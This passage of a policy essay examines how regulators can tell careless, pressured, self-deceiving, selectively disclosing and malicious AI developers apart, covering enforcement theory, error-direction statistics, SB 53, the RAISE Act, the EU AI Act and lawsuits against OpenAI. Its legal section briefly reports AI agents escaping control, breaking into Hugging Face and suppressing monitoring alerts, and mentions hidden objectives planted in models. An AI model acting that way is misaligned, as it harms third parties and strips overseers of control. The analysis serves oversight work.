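The pyramid also raises a problem of fairness, because it bases punishment on how cooperative the firm is. A courteous developer with a dangerous model could get advice while a rude one is fined for a paperwork error. Baldwin and Black relay the legal scholar Karen Yeung's argument that this neglects proportionality and consistency. Developers who commit the same misconduct should surely all face some penalty, even if the courteous ones face a smaller one.

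Tit for tat works best when the two sides meet repeatedly. Leading developers release models every few weeks, so a regulator would have plenty of chances to respond. But a malicious developer that wants to plant a hidden objective in a widely used model may need to cheat only once, and can cooperate perfectly until then.

The pyramid is also weak when the regulator can't see misconduct, because a developer's conduct reveals its type only if somebody can check it. English fishing quotas relied heavily on boats reporting their own catches. According to Baldwin and Black, boats under-reported extensively, and nobody could establish how many violations went undetected. Similarly, a developer that reports a false 19 and answers every letter promptly looks cooperative, so the regulator stays at the base of the pyramid.

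### The Harrington paradox

A good record of compliance is also hard to interpret. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington noted that firms mostly complied with American environmental regulations even though inspectors rarely visited, violators rarely paid a penalty, and the fines were low compared with the cost of compliance.

Suppose obeying a pollution rule costs a plant $100,000 a year. Inspectors have a 10% chance of catching a violation, and they impose a $20,000 fine on one in five of the violators they catch. The expected fine is 0.1 × 0.2 × $20,000, or $400. A firm that considered only the current year's costs would break the rule every year.

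Harrington's explanation was that inspectors concentrate on firms they suspect, so a plant that breaks a rule may face years of close attention, which costs more than the fine. Other economists have suggested that firms report their own violations in return for leniency, or that managers care about their self-image. The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. When Norway's pollution agency examined firms in 2001, it found minor violations at 80% of them and no serious ones. Norway punished serious violations severely, so even a calculating firm might have committed only minor ones.

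Two studies of Australian nursing homes suggest that the chance of being caught affects compliance more than the punishment does. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 small organisations. Those who thought inspectors were likely to detect violations complied somewhat better, though the support for this was only partial. The expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no clear difference. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) again found partial support for the effect of detection, using data from homes inspected between 1988 and 1990.

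An AI developer has far more money at stake than a nursing home, so large penalties may matter more to it. But given the paradox, a regulator shouldn't read too much into good behaviour. If the fine for lateness is trivial, a developer that publishes every system card on time may be conscientious, worried about closer inspection, or willing to publish a card that omits the bad results.

### Signs that a regulator can use

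A regulator can learn more from a developer's conduct when behaving well would put a developer with something to hide at a disadvantage. The table lists three signs and what each would probably look like for each grade of developer. The entries are inferences from how each grade goes wrong, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

| Grade | Response to bad news | Response to a costly check | Direction of its errors |
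|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | Corrects the claim once somebody points out the fault | Accepts, though its records may be poor | Both ways, apart from any lean built into the test |
| Pressured developer | Agrees that more work is needed, but after the release | Accepts if the launch date doesn't move | In its favour, mostly through work it skipped |
| Convenient reasoning | Argues sincerely, and checks bad news harder than good | Accepts, expecting to be proved right | In its favour, mostly in matters of judgement |
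| Selective disclosure | Leaves it out | Accepts checks of what it published, resists a list of everything else | Few outright errors, but omissions in its favour |
| Malicious developer | Offers innocent explanations and changes them as evidence comes in | Accepts checks it can prepare for | In its favour, unless it has disguised the pattern |

When a problem comes to light, a regulator can look at who found it, how soon the developer reported it, and what the developer gave up as a result. OpenAI did well on all three when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found the faults itself, announced them and gave up the release. Volkswagen did badly, because outsiders found the high emissions and the company spent more than a year explaining them away.

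The regulator can also compare how a developer treats favorable and unfavorable results. It could use a log of which transcripts people reopened to see whether they rechecked one kind of result more than the other, even if they believed they had been fair.

A developer's agreement to a costly check is informative only if the check would cost a dishonest developer more than an honest one. Suppose a retest costs the developer $1 million and has an 80% chance of exposing a false score, and exposure would block a release worth $500 million. A developer that believes its score expects to lose only the $1 million fee, while one that knows its score is false expects to lose $401 million. Either could pay the fee, so the regulator couldn't distinguish them by the fee alone. Because of the added risk of exposure, a developer that agrees to the retest probably believes its score.

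A developer's response to a proposed retest can help show whether it believes its own claims, but not whether they are true. A careless developer would accept the retest, and so would one that reasons its way to convenient conclusions. A refusal is harder to interpret, since an honest developer may fear leaks or be unable to spare the staff. The regulator could offer a choice of two or three equally rigorous checks and see whether the developer rejects them all.

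### Nine errors out of ten

The direction of a developer's errors can help to separate carelessness from the other grades. Suppose an auditor finds ten errors in a developer's safety tests, and nine of them made the model look safer than it was. If carelessness is equally likely to push a result either way, each error is like a coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. In ten of these, exactly nine errors favour the developer, and in one, all ten do. So the chance of nine or more is

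(10 + 1) / 1,024 = 1.1%

Something other than bad luck is then probably the cause. But the calculation assumes that careless errors are equally likely to help or hurt the developer, and in hazard tests they usually aren't. A crashed tool or a poor prompt makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, whatever the developer wants. If 70% of careless errors favour the developer, the chance that at least nine out of ten will do so rises to 15%. If 80% do, the chance is 38%, and the pattern is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

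A regulator can get round this by also checking tests on which the same developer wants a high score, such as the coding benchmarks it advertises. Crashed tools should lower those scores too. Suppose nine of ten errors lowered the hazard scores, but only three of ten lowered the coding scores. If errors were equally likely to lower scores in both kinds of test, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways of dividing the 12 score-lowering errors between the two groups). The developer may simply have investigated every disappointing coding score and left the pleasing hazard scores alone. Such selective checking is more than carelessness, though it needn't involve a lie.

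The auditor has to count causes of error rather than failed tasks. In the original example, one crashed tool made the careless developer's model fail seven tasks, which counts as one error. If the auditor treated the failures as seven separate errors, the chance of all seven favouring the developer would be one in 128, and an innocent developer would look guilty.

The auditor should also consider how many developers it has tested. A purely careless developer has a 1.1% chance of failing the coin-toss version of the test by bad luck, so if the auditor tests 20 such developers, there is a 19% chance that at least one will fail. The auditor should therefore respond to a failure by opening an investigation rather than imposing a penalty.

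Even if nine out of ten errors favor the developer, the cause could be pressure, convenient reasoning or deceit. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know what people believed when they made each decision, which also affects how the law treats them. The original test plan and the log of reopened transcripts would help. A team that welcomes a thorough retest despite its lopsided errors is more likely to be fooling itself than lying.

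### How a developer could fake the signs

Developers will learn what the regulator looks for. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that business people put their best selves forward when inspectors visit, and that good inspectors encourage this. It does no harm if making a good impression requires doing the work. A developer that tests for four weeks only to impress the regulator has still done the testing. It is a problem when a developer can appear trustworthy without doing the work.

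After an earlier round of enforcement, one American nursing home had to write goals into its residents' care plans, and it chose goals that were easy to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". Braithwaite and colleagues also complain that a complicated system of quality indicators drew talented nurses away from caring for residents and into managing the codes.

An AI developer could fake openness by announcing minor bad news. It might report a three-day delay in one test and keep quiet about the run that scored 26. It could accept an expensive audit after making sure the auditor sees a weaker model. It could also undermine the test for one-sided errors by publishing corrections to four trivial errors that went against it. Nine errors out of ten in its favour would then become nine out of 14, and a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 14 tosses about 21% of the time.

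An auditor can make it harder for a developer to fake an honest-looking pattern of errors by choosing which results to recheck, instead of relying on the errors that the developer announces. The auditor should choose the sample before looking at any results, and record how far each error moved the score as well as its direction. Otherwise, four errors that each lowered the score by a tenth of a point could seem to balance one that raised it by seven points. The sample should include records from before the developer knew about the test, because it is harder to fake the pattern afterwards without falsifying old files. A malicious developer may be willing to falsify them, so the auditor also needs some results that the developer never controlled, such as an unannounced retest of the public model.

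## What do current laws assume about developers' honesty?

Even after a regulator works out why a developer published a false 19, it still needs a law that covers that conduct. Courts have long graded fault by what a wrongdoer knew and wanted, on a scale much like the five grades.

A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, whether or not they noticed the danger. They are reckless if they notice a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Wilful blindness is harder to define, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the US Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid learning it. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. Knowledge means being aware of the fact, and intent means aiming at the result.

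The careless developer is usually negligent, unless a careful tester would also have missed the crashed tool. The pressured developer is reckless if its managers saw a serious risk in testing for only one week. The managers were wilfully blind if they stopped because they expected bad results from a second week. The malicious developer acts with intent. The selective discloser does too, but it has made no false statement, so a court may find that it had a guilty mind without having committed a forbidden act.

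Convenient reasoning doesn't fit well into the legal categories of fault. The team that struck out seven successes wasn't reckless, because it saw no risk that the figure of 19 was wrong, and it wasn't wilfully blind, because it checked the results twice. That leaves negligence, but a defence lawyer could show that each of the seven decisions was reasonable. Much of the fault lies in the team's failure to reread the other 74 transcripts. Even if a court noticed this, it would put the team in the same category as the developer with the crashed tool, although better software would fix only that developer's problem.

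Courts also differ on whose knowledge counts when a company's testers know more than its executives. In 1987 a US appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's employees knew. In fraud cases, many courts instead look for one person who made or approved the statement and knew it was false.

### Four sets of rules

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it | State of mind |
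|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The state's attorney general | None for breaking its own framework; false statements are excused if sincere and reasonable |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, subject to rules from a new state office | The developer | The new office and the attorney general | Knowledge in an earlier version; the final one is closer to California's |
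| EU AI Act | The developer, within a code of practice | The developer, with outside evaluators for some models | The European Commission | Intent or negligence |
| US deception law | Lawmakers, agencies and courts | The company, often under subpoena | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Usually none |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use outside assessors. The act doesn't set the thresholds or require an audit. The developer in the example could raise its limit from 20 tasks to 30 if it published the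 change and a justification within 30 days.

The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the developer knew a statement was false. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Careless developers and convenient reasoners easily meet the good-faith condition, so their cases depend on whether the belief was reasonable.

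The exemption doesn't cover a large developer that breaks its own framework, even by honest mistake. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, three more weeks of testing cost the pressured developer $60 million in lost sales, so a single $1 million penalty wouldn't change its decision.

A developer may redact trade secrets or security details from a published document, but it has to describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover a redacted score of 26. The rule doesn't help if the developer never put the score in the document.

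New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* recounts that the legislature removed mandatory outside audits after industry opposition. Illinois has since adopted such audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York still gains an office in its Department of Financial Services that can issue rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

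An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions, according to The National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also lists a ban on false or misleading statements in the amended act. That ban can cover careless developers and those who reason their way to convenient conclusions if it follows California's wording, but not if New York still has to prove knowledge.

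The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory writes its own safety framework and reports on its models to the European Commission. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

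The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model and appoint experts to test it. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently" up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The same fines apply to incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. This is the clearest rule against selective disclosure in any of the four laws. A developer that is free to leave the 26 out of its system card would have to include it in its answer to the Commission, but only if the Commission knew to ask for it.

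### Deception without intent

US consumer-protection law is older and broader. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. Under a 1984 policy, advertisers also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. This rule fits the case of the pressured developer, because a company that advertises "extensive" testing after one week may lack that basis whatever the true score is. The law could also cover the one-sided recount. But the FTC might struggle to show that a technical table in a system card influenced ordinary customers, and it usually can't impose a fine for a first deception.

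In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a source who said the agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Comparing internal records with marketing is a good way to find selective disclosure. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

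States have similar laws, and Florida sued OpenAI under its own in June 2026. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". A state can read a developer's public statements, but it usually needs the developer's own files to show that those statements are false.

### The Midas Project's allegations

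The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has repeatedly broken SB 53, which OpenAI denies. The two were already in conflict. *OpenAI targets another nonprofit in surging campaign against critics* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed the group that year during its legal fight with Elon Musk and accused it of taking Musk's money. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, denied the accusation.

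The first allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against misalignment in models with "High" hacking ability, and OpenAI treated this model as High. The Midas Project says the company released it without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI judged it could not do. The company conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

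The model may well have been safe enough, but OpenAI decided what its rule meant in the same document that announced the release, much as the team in the example invented "partial successes" after seeing the total. OpenAI also handled two uncertainties differently. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, reports no definitive evidence that the model had High hacking ability, but OpenAI applied that level anyway. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy either, and there it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that the safeguards weren't required. OpenAI may have reasoned its way to a convenient answer, or it may have found its substitute tests convincing.

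The later allegations concern GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes, with risk tiers from 1 to 3. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI never published the tiers for these models, and that outsiders therefore can't tell whether it applied the right safeguards. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. The company says that the older framework is still the basis of its approach and that the new one explains how its practices comply with the law.

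Both sides can find support in the text. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the results of assessments made under their legal framework, and OpenAI states that the new document is that framework, which favours the Midas Project. But OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model.

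Johnston describes SB 53 as asking a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A vague plan is harder to break. A developer that promises four weeks of testing violates the law if it stops after one, but it might not if it had promised only "appropriate" testing. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and in February that office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

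### California's complaint

The suit California brought rests on other laws. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, state officials said the break-in hadn't triggered SB 53, according to Mission Local. Under that act, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a tougher law.

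On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

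Officials have attributed the same events to several kinds of fault. In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had let a model loose "without reasonable controls or oversight", which describes negligence. A letter from state attorneys general (2026) quoted press reports that employees struggled to keep up with the data from their tests, which also sounds more like carelessness than deceit. California goes further, saying OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. Taking a known danger without good reason is recklessness. One sentence of the complaint, quoted in tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (2026), alleges poor safety procedures, disregard for the public, knowing tests of a dangerous product and misleading statements all together.

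A charge of deceit depends on what OpenAI said and what the speakers knew. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the attorney general's office as saying that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Staff who missed a sign were at most negligent, but staff who ignored one may have been reckless. The New York Times account suggests that employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. If executives gave the assurances after those warnings, the assurances look deceptive, but they could be an honest mistake if whoever wrote them had never heard the warnings.

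California may not have to settle this to win, because a business practice can be "fraudulent" under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. But wilfulness can raise the penalty. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The sum could be far larger if the court counted each misleading communication as a violation, as California courts have sometimes done. This gives the state a reason to plead deception as well as unsafe testing. The state also wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct.

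OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major labs had found, The Vanguard USA reports. He cited the company's technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. The complaint describes that cooperation as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

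That other labs also had trouble overseeing their models is a better defense against a claim of negligence than against one of deception. Competitors' practices are evidence, though not conclusive, of what a reasonable developer would do. In 1932 a US court blamed the owner of two tugboats for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none. But if a developer said its oversight was constant when it wasn't, that statement was false regardless of what happened at other labs.

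The state also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI supplied both the count of 80 and an October report, cited in the complaint, that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer that never counted its incidents would have given the state less evidence. Courts could reduce this disincentive to count and disclose incidents by lowering penalties for those a company reports itself.

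### Which grades each law reaches

The entries below apply each law's wording to the false 19. The column for the two state laws assumes that New York, like California, doesn't require proof of knowledge.

| Grade | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act | US deception law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | Yes, if its belief was unreasonable | Yes, if it was negligent | Yes, if the claim mattered to consumers |
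| Pressured developer | Yes, if it broke its framework or overstated its testing | Yes, if the testing fell short of the rules | Yes, if it advertised the testing without a reasonable basis |
| Convenient reasoning | Only if a court looks past the seven defensible decisions | Same difficulty | Yes in principle, since sincerity is no defence |
| Selective disclosure | Yes for misleading half-truths; less clearly for silence | Yes, once the Commission asks for the missing result | Yes for half-truths and some omissions |
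| Malicious developer | Yes for false statements, if somebody can prove them | Yes, with the same proviso | Yes, if the deception reached consumers |

As written, these laws assume less honesty than their reliance on developers' documents suggests, and even a sincere developer can break all of them. In practice, they depend much more on developers' honesty. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can set a limit of 20, run the test itself and report a result of 19, and nobody has to repeat the test before the release.

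## Why is a choice between "honest" and "adversarial" misleading?

A regulator could stop relying on developers' documents by treating every developer as a possible liar. It would then need only two categories, "honest" and "adversarial", and would build its checks for adversarial developers. People who design secure computer systems or verify arms treaties often work this way, for good reasons.

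### The case for assuming the worst

Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes a reliable program, which has to survive the random faults of "Murphy's computer", from a secure program, which has to survive "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent makes things fail at the worst possible time. Protection against random faults is not enough against such an opponent, who will look for the one failure that nobody prepared for.

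Cryptographers make the same distinction when several parties who don't trust each other compute something from their private data, such as the winner of a sealed-bid auction. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for doing this, describes two standard adversaries. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn the others' secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false data and colluding. Methods that withstand malicious parties make every party prove that it is following the rules, so motives no longer matter. The US standards agency NIST applies a similar principle, "zero trust", to office networks.

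The same argument applies to AI developers. Nobody can observe what the developer behind a false 19 was thinking, and a developer can fake the signs of a more trustworthy grade. A check that works even when the developer lies doesn't require anyone to judge the developer's character.

Nuclear arms control shows the risk of relying on declarations. For 20 years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared, at the sites they had declared. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood recalls that the inspections were compared to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there. The agency has since searched for undeclared activity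 too.

It also began to tailor its checks to each state. For example, if it concludes that a state has declared everything, it can inspect some power reactors once a year instead of four times. In 2012 Russia and other states objected that such tailoring could lead to political and subjective judgements. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia's delegate to a 2026 treaty conference still demanded respect for "the presumption of innocence". A regulator that called one AI company careless and its rival malicious would probably face the same complaint.

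### The case for assuming the best

Others would presume good faith, because developers have most of the information and often decide how much to share. A company that expects suspicion may send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes that states have rarely used challenge inspections, which look into suspected violations, and wants governments to stop assuming that such an inspection is an accusation.

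But good faith doesn't make a claim true, as the careless developer's 19 shows. A regulator can avoid giving offence by running the same checks on every developer. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues explain that safety cases start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer without calling it dishonest.

Both simple views have a long history. SIPRI's Cold War-era book *Verification* criticizes enthusiasts who think all is well because satellites can read licence plates, and "professional fear-mongers" who invent bizarre ways to cheat.

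### Between honest and malicious

Cryptographers have found that two categories are too few. Aumann and Lindell argue in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that assuming semi-honest behaviour is often too trusting, while protection against malicious parties is "excessive and expensive" in many settings. They add a third category, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They think this describes many companies, which can't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

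The method guarantees a minimum chance, ε, of catching any cheat. In the basic version, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the calculation. The other party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining copy. A party that rigged one copy has a 50% chance of being caught. If there are ten copies and the other party opens nine, the chance is 90%. The version that needs the least work takes only about twice as much as a method that assumes semi-honest parties.

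Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from a false score that goes unnoticed and lose $300 million if somebody exposed it. On those figures alone, cheating pays only if the chance of exposure is below 25%, so a check with a 50% chance of exposing it (ε = 50%) is enough to deter the developer. The regulator doesn't have to work out which developers are covert adversaries, because they all face the same 50% chance.

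Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, reached a similar conclusion about networks of computers with different owners. Engineers had traditionally classed computers as correct or faulty, and their methods worked only if the number of faulty ones stayed below a set limit. But every owner may gain by deviating from the rules, so counting selfish computers as faulty could put the network over that limit. Aiyer and colleagues gave selfish computers their own category and designed the rules so that owners benefit from following them. In a network of 11 computers, their design can tolerate three faulty ones even if the other eight are all selfish.

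They still put broken and malicious computers in one category. That works in a network because enough other computers can make up for a bad one, whatever is wrong with it. A regulator often has only one developer's test of one model, so it needs to know whether a tool crashed or somebody lied.

Arms control also distinguishes between types of violations. Ifft separates technical violations, such as mistakes in declarations or missed deadlines, from a "material breach" that could defeat the treaty's purpose.

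Planning for the worst can also misdirect money. Designers of early cash machines prepared for skilled technical attacks, but only two of hundreds of documented security failures involved one. The rest came from errors in designing or running the machines.

### A thousand safety claims

The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 developers each make one safety claim. Of these developers, 45% are careful and honest, 5% are malicious, and the other 50% fall in between: they are careless or pressured, reason conveniently, or disclose selectively. The careful developers' claims are false 4% of the time, the middle group's 30% and the malicious developers' 90%. The number of false claims is then

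450 × 0.04 + 500 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.90 = 18 + 150 + 45 = 213

So 21% of all claims are false, and the middle group makes 70% of the false ones.

A regulator with only two categories has to put the middle group in one of them. It will expect 4% of the group's claims to be false if it counts the group as honest, or 90% if it counts the group as adversarial.

Suppose a regulator can afford to apply only one of two checks to all developers. Retests guided by the developer's test plan and list of runs catch 80% of the false claims made by careful and middle developers, but only 20% of those made by malicious ones. Attested records of every run catch 40% of the false claims made by careful and middle developers and 90% of those made by malicious ones.

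| | Three groups | Middle counted as honest | Middle counted as adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims expected | 213 (21%) | 83 (8%) | 513 (51%) |
| Share blamed on malice | 21% | 54% | 96% |
| False claims that guided retests should catch | 143 | 39 | 113 |
| False claims that attested records should catch | 108 | 56 | 453 |

One of the two mistakes makes it look as if a few crooks cause most of a small problem, and the other as if most developers are crooks. Yet both would lead the regulator to buy attested records, which actually catch 35 fewer false claims than retests. Both counts leave out careless and pressured developers, whose errors attested records often just certify.

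The size of the budget would differ, though. A regulator that expects 8% of claims to be false might buy attestation for a few suspects and accept all other developers' claims without it, including the middle group's 150 false ones. A regulator that expects 51% might demand attestation from every developer. If it rejected all claims by "adversarial" developers until they complied, it would reject 350 true ones from the middle group.

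The advantage of retests depends on the invented figures. This table changes one at a time:

| Figure | In the example | Attested records do better |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious developers, with the middle group shrinking to make room | 5% | Above about 10% |
| False claims in the middle group | 30% | Below about 12% |
| Errors by careful and middle developers that retests catch | 80% | Below about 59% |
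| Harm from a missed fabrication, compared with a missed error | The same | Above about 2.1 times |

The last reversal is the most likely, because a fabricated claim may conceal a hidden objective, which could easily do more than twice the harm of an honest error. In that case, the regulator should buy attested records. But it must count all three groups separately to see that its choice depends on this comparison of harms. If it merged them into two groups, in either way, attestation would look better even when the harms were equal, so the regulator would have no reason to compare them.

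### Writing the assumption beside the claim

Someone writing a safety case can state what each claim assumes about the developer, which grade of conduct would make that assumption false, and how an outsider could check whether it holds. They then don't have to guess what kind of developer will rely on the safety case.

Current practice does not go this far. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues has an entry for assumptions, but none for the developer's competence or honesty. The assumptions entry allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and calls for a new case once the model has improved beyond that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance. The graders credited the framework with some awareness that a model might deceive its overseers, which is a different concern from a company deceiving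 them.

Other industries are more used to stating assumptions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites standards for industrial electronics, cars and railways, under which makers supply a component with the conditions for using it safely. A developer assumption would add to these instructions a statement of what the buyer should believe about the maker.

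For the 100 hazardous tasks, one entry might read as follows.

**Claim:** The released model solves fewer than 20 of the 100 tasks when it has an attacker's tools.

**Evidence:** It solved 19 in the run that the developer had registered in advance as the one that counts.

**Valid until:** The model or its tools change, or six months have passed.

| Developer assumption | Grade that would break it | Outside check |
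|---|---|---|
| The tools worked, and the tested model is the released one | Careless developer | Compare the hashes of the two models and rerun the tasks with working tools |
| The testers had the full four weeks | Pressured developer | Compare the original test plan with the work logs, and finish any skipped work |
| The graders treated successes and failures alike | Convenient reasoning | Have an outsider grade all 100 transcripts without seeing the first grades |
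| No other relevant run scored 20 or more | Selective disclosure | Read the register of runs and ask staff about missing ones |
| The records and the model are genuine | Malicious developer | Attest the test, then compare the model with the public product from ordinary accounts |

Each of the five false 19s would probably fail the check in its own row. If nobody has done the last check, the author should qualify the claim with "provided the developer has not falsified the records or substituted the model". A customer can then decide whether to accept that risk. The expiry line follows *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which recommends that developers name the exact version under review and the changes that would invalidate the case.

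This also answers part of Russia's complaint about subjective judgements, because the regulator asks every developer the same five questions and doesn't have to judge anyone's character.

### Cost, false precision and gaming

A safety case with 50 claims would need 250 such checks, but some of that work can be shared. One register of runs can serve every claim that rests on a test, and so can one comparison of hashes. The author could also limit full entries to claims that would change the release decision if they were false. Buhl and colleagues expect templates to reduce the work of documentation. The last row would still take a lot of effort, and for many claims the honest entry will be "not checked".

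The grades may also suggest more precision than anyone has. No one knows what share of developers fall in the middle group or how often their claims are false, and a regulator could believe the 30% just because it appears in a table. It is safer to use such figures to find where a decision would change, as with the 10% and the 2.1 above, and the safety-case entry needs no probabilities at all. Using only two categories still involves guesswork, because it implicitly sets the middle group's rate of false claims at either 4% or 90%.

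Gaming is the most serious of the three objections. A developer could name a weak check in each row, or claim carelessness after being caught lying. Buhl and colleagues warn that inadequate safety cases may sometimes pass because reviewing them is subjective, though fixed rules also have loopholes. The reviewer should therefore choose the checks, and claiming carelessness should carry a penalty, such as a full retest at the developer's expense. A malicious developer could still complete the first four rows perfectly with forged records, a problem that only the last row addresses.

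### When to assume the worst

According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a Congressional Research Service report, the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. By that standard, the need to assume the worst depends on what anyone could still do after discovering a lie.

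If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it once a retest returns 26, although some harm may already have occurred. The developer can't withdraw published weights, so before publication a regulator should demand evidence that would convince someone who thought the developer was lying.

The same applies when the developer wouldn't mind being caught. A 90% chance of exposure may deter a company that wants to keep its customers, but it may not deter a hostile state. Baker and colleagues therefore want checks between countries to work even against states that are determined to conceal violations. A regulator should also assume the worst about a developer's other records once it has found a forged one. It should do the same wherever this takes almost no effort, as with publishing a hash.

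Even the strictest checks leave some doubt. Ifft thinks no one could certify with complete confidence that no undiscovered illegal nuclear weapons exist anywhere.
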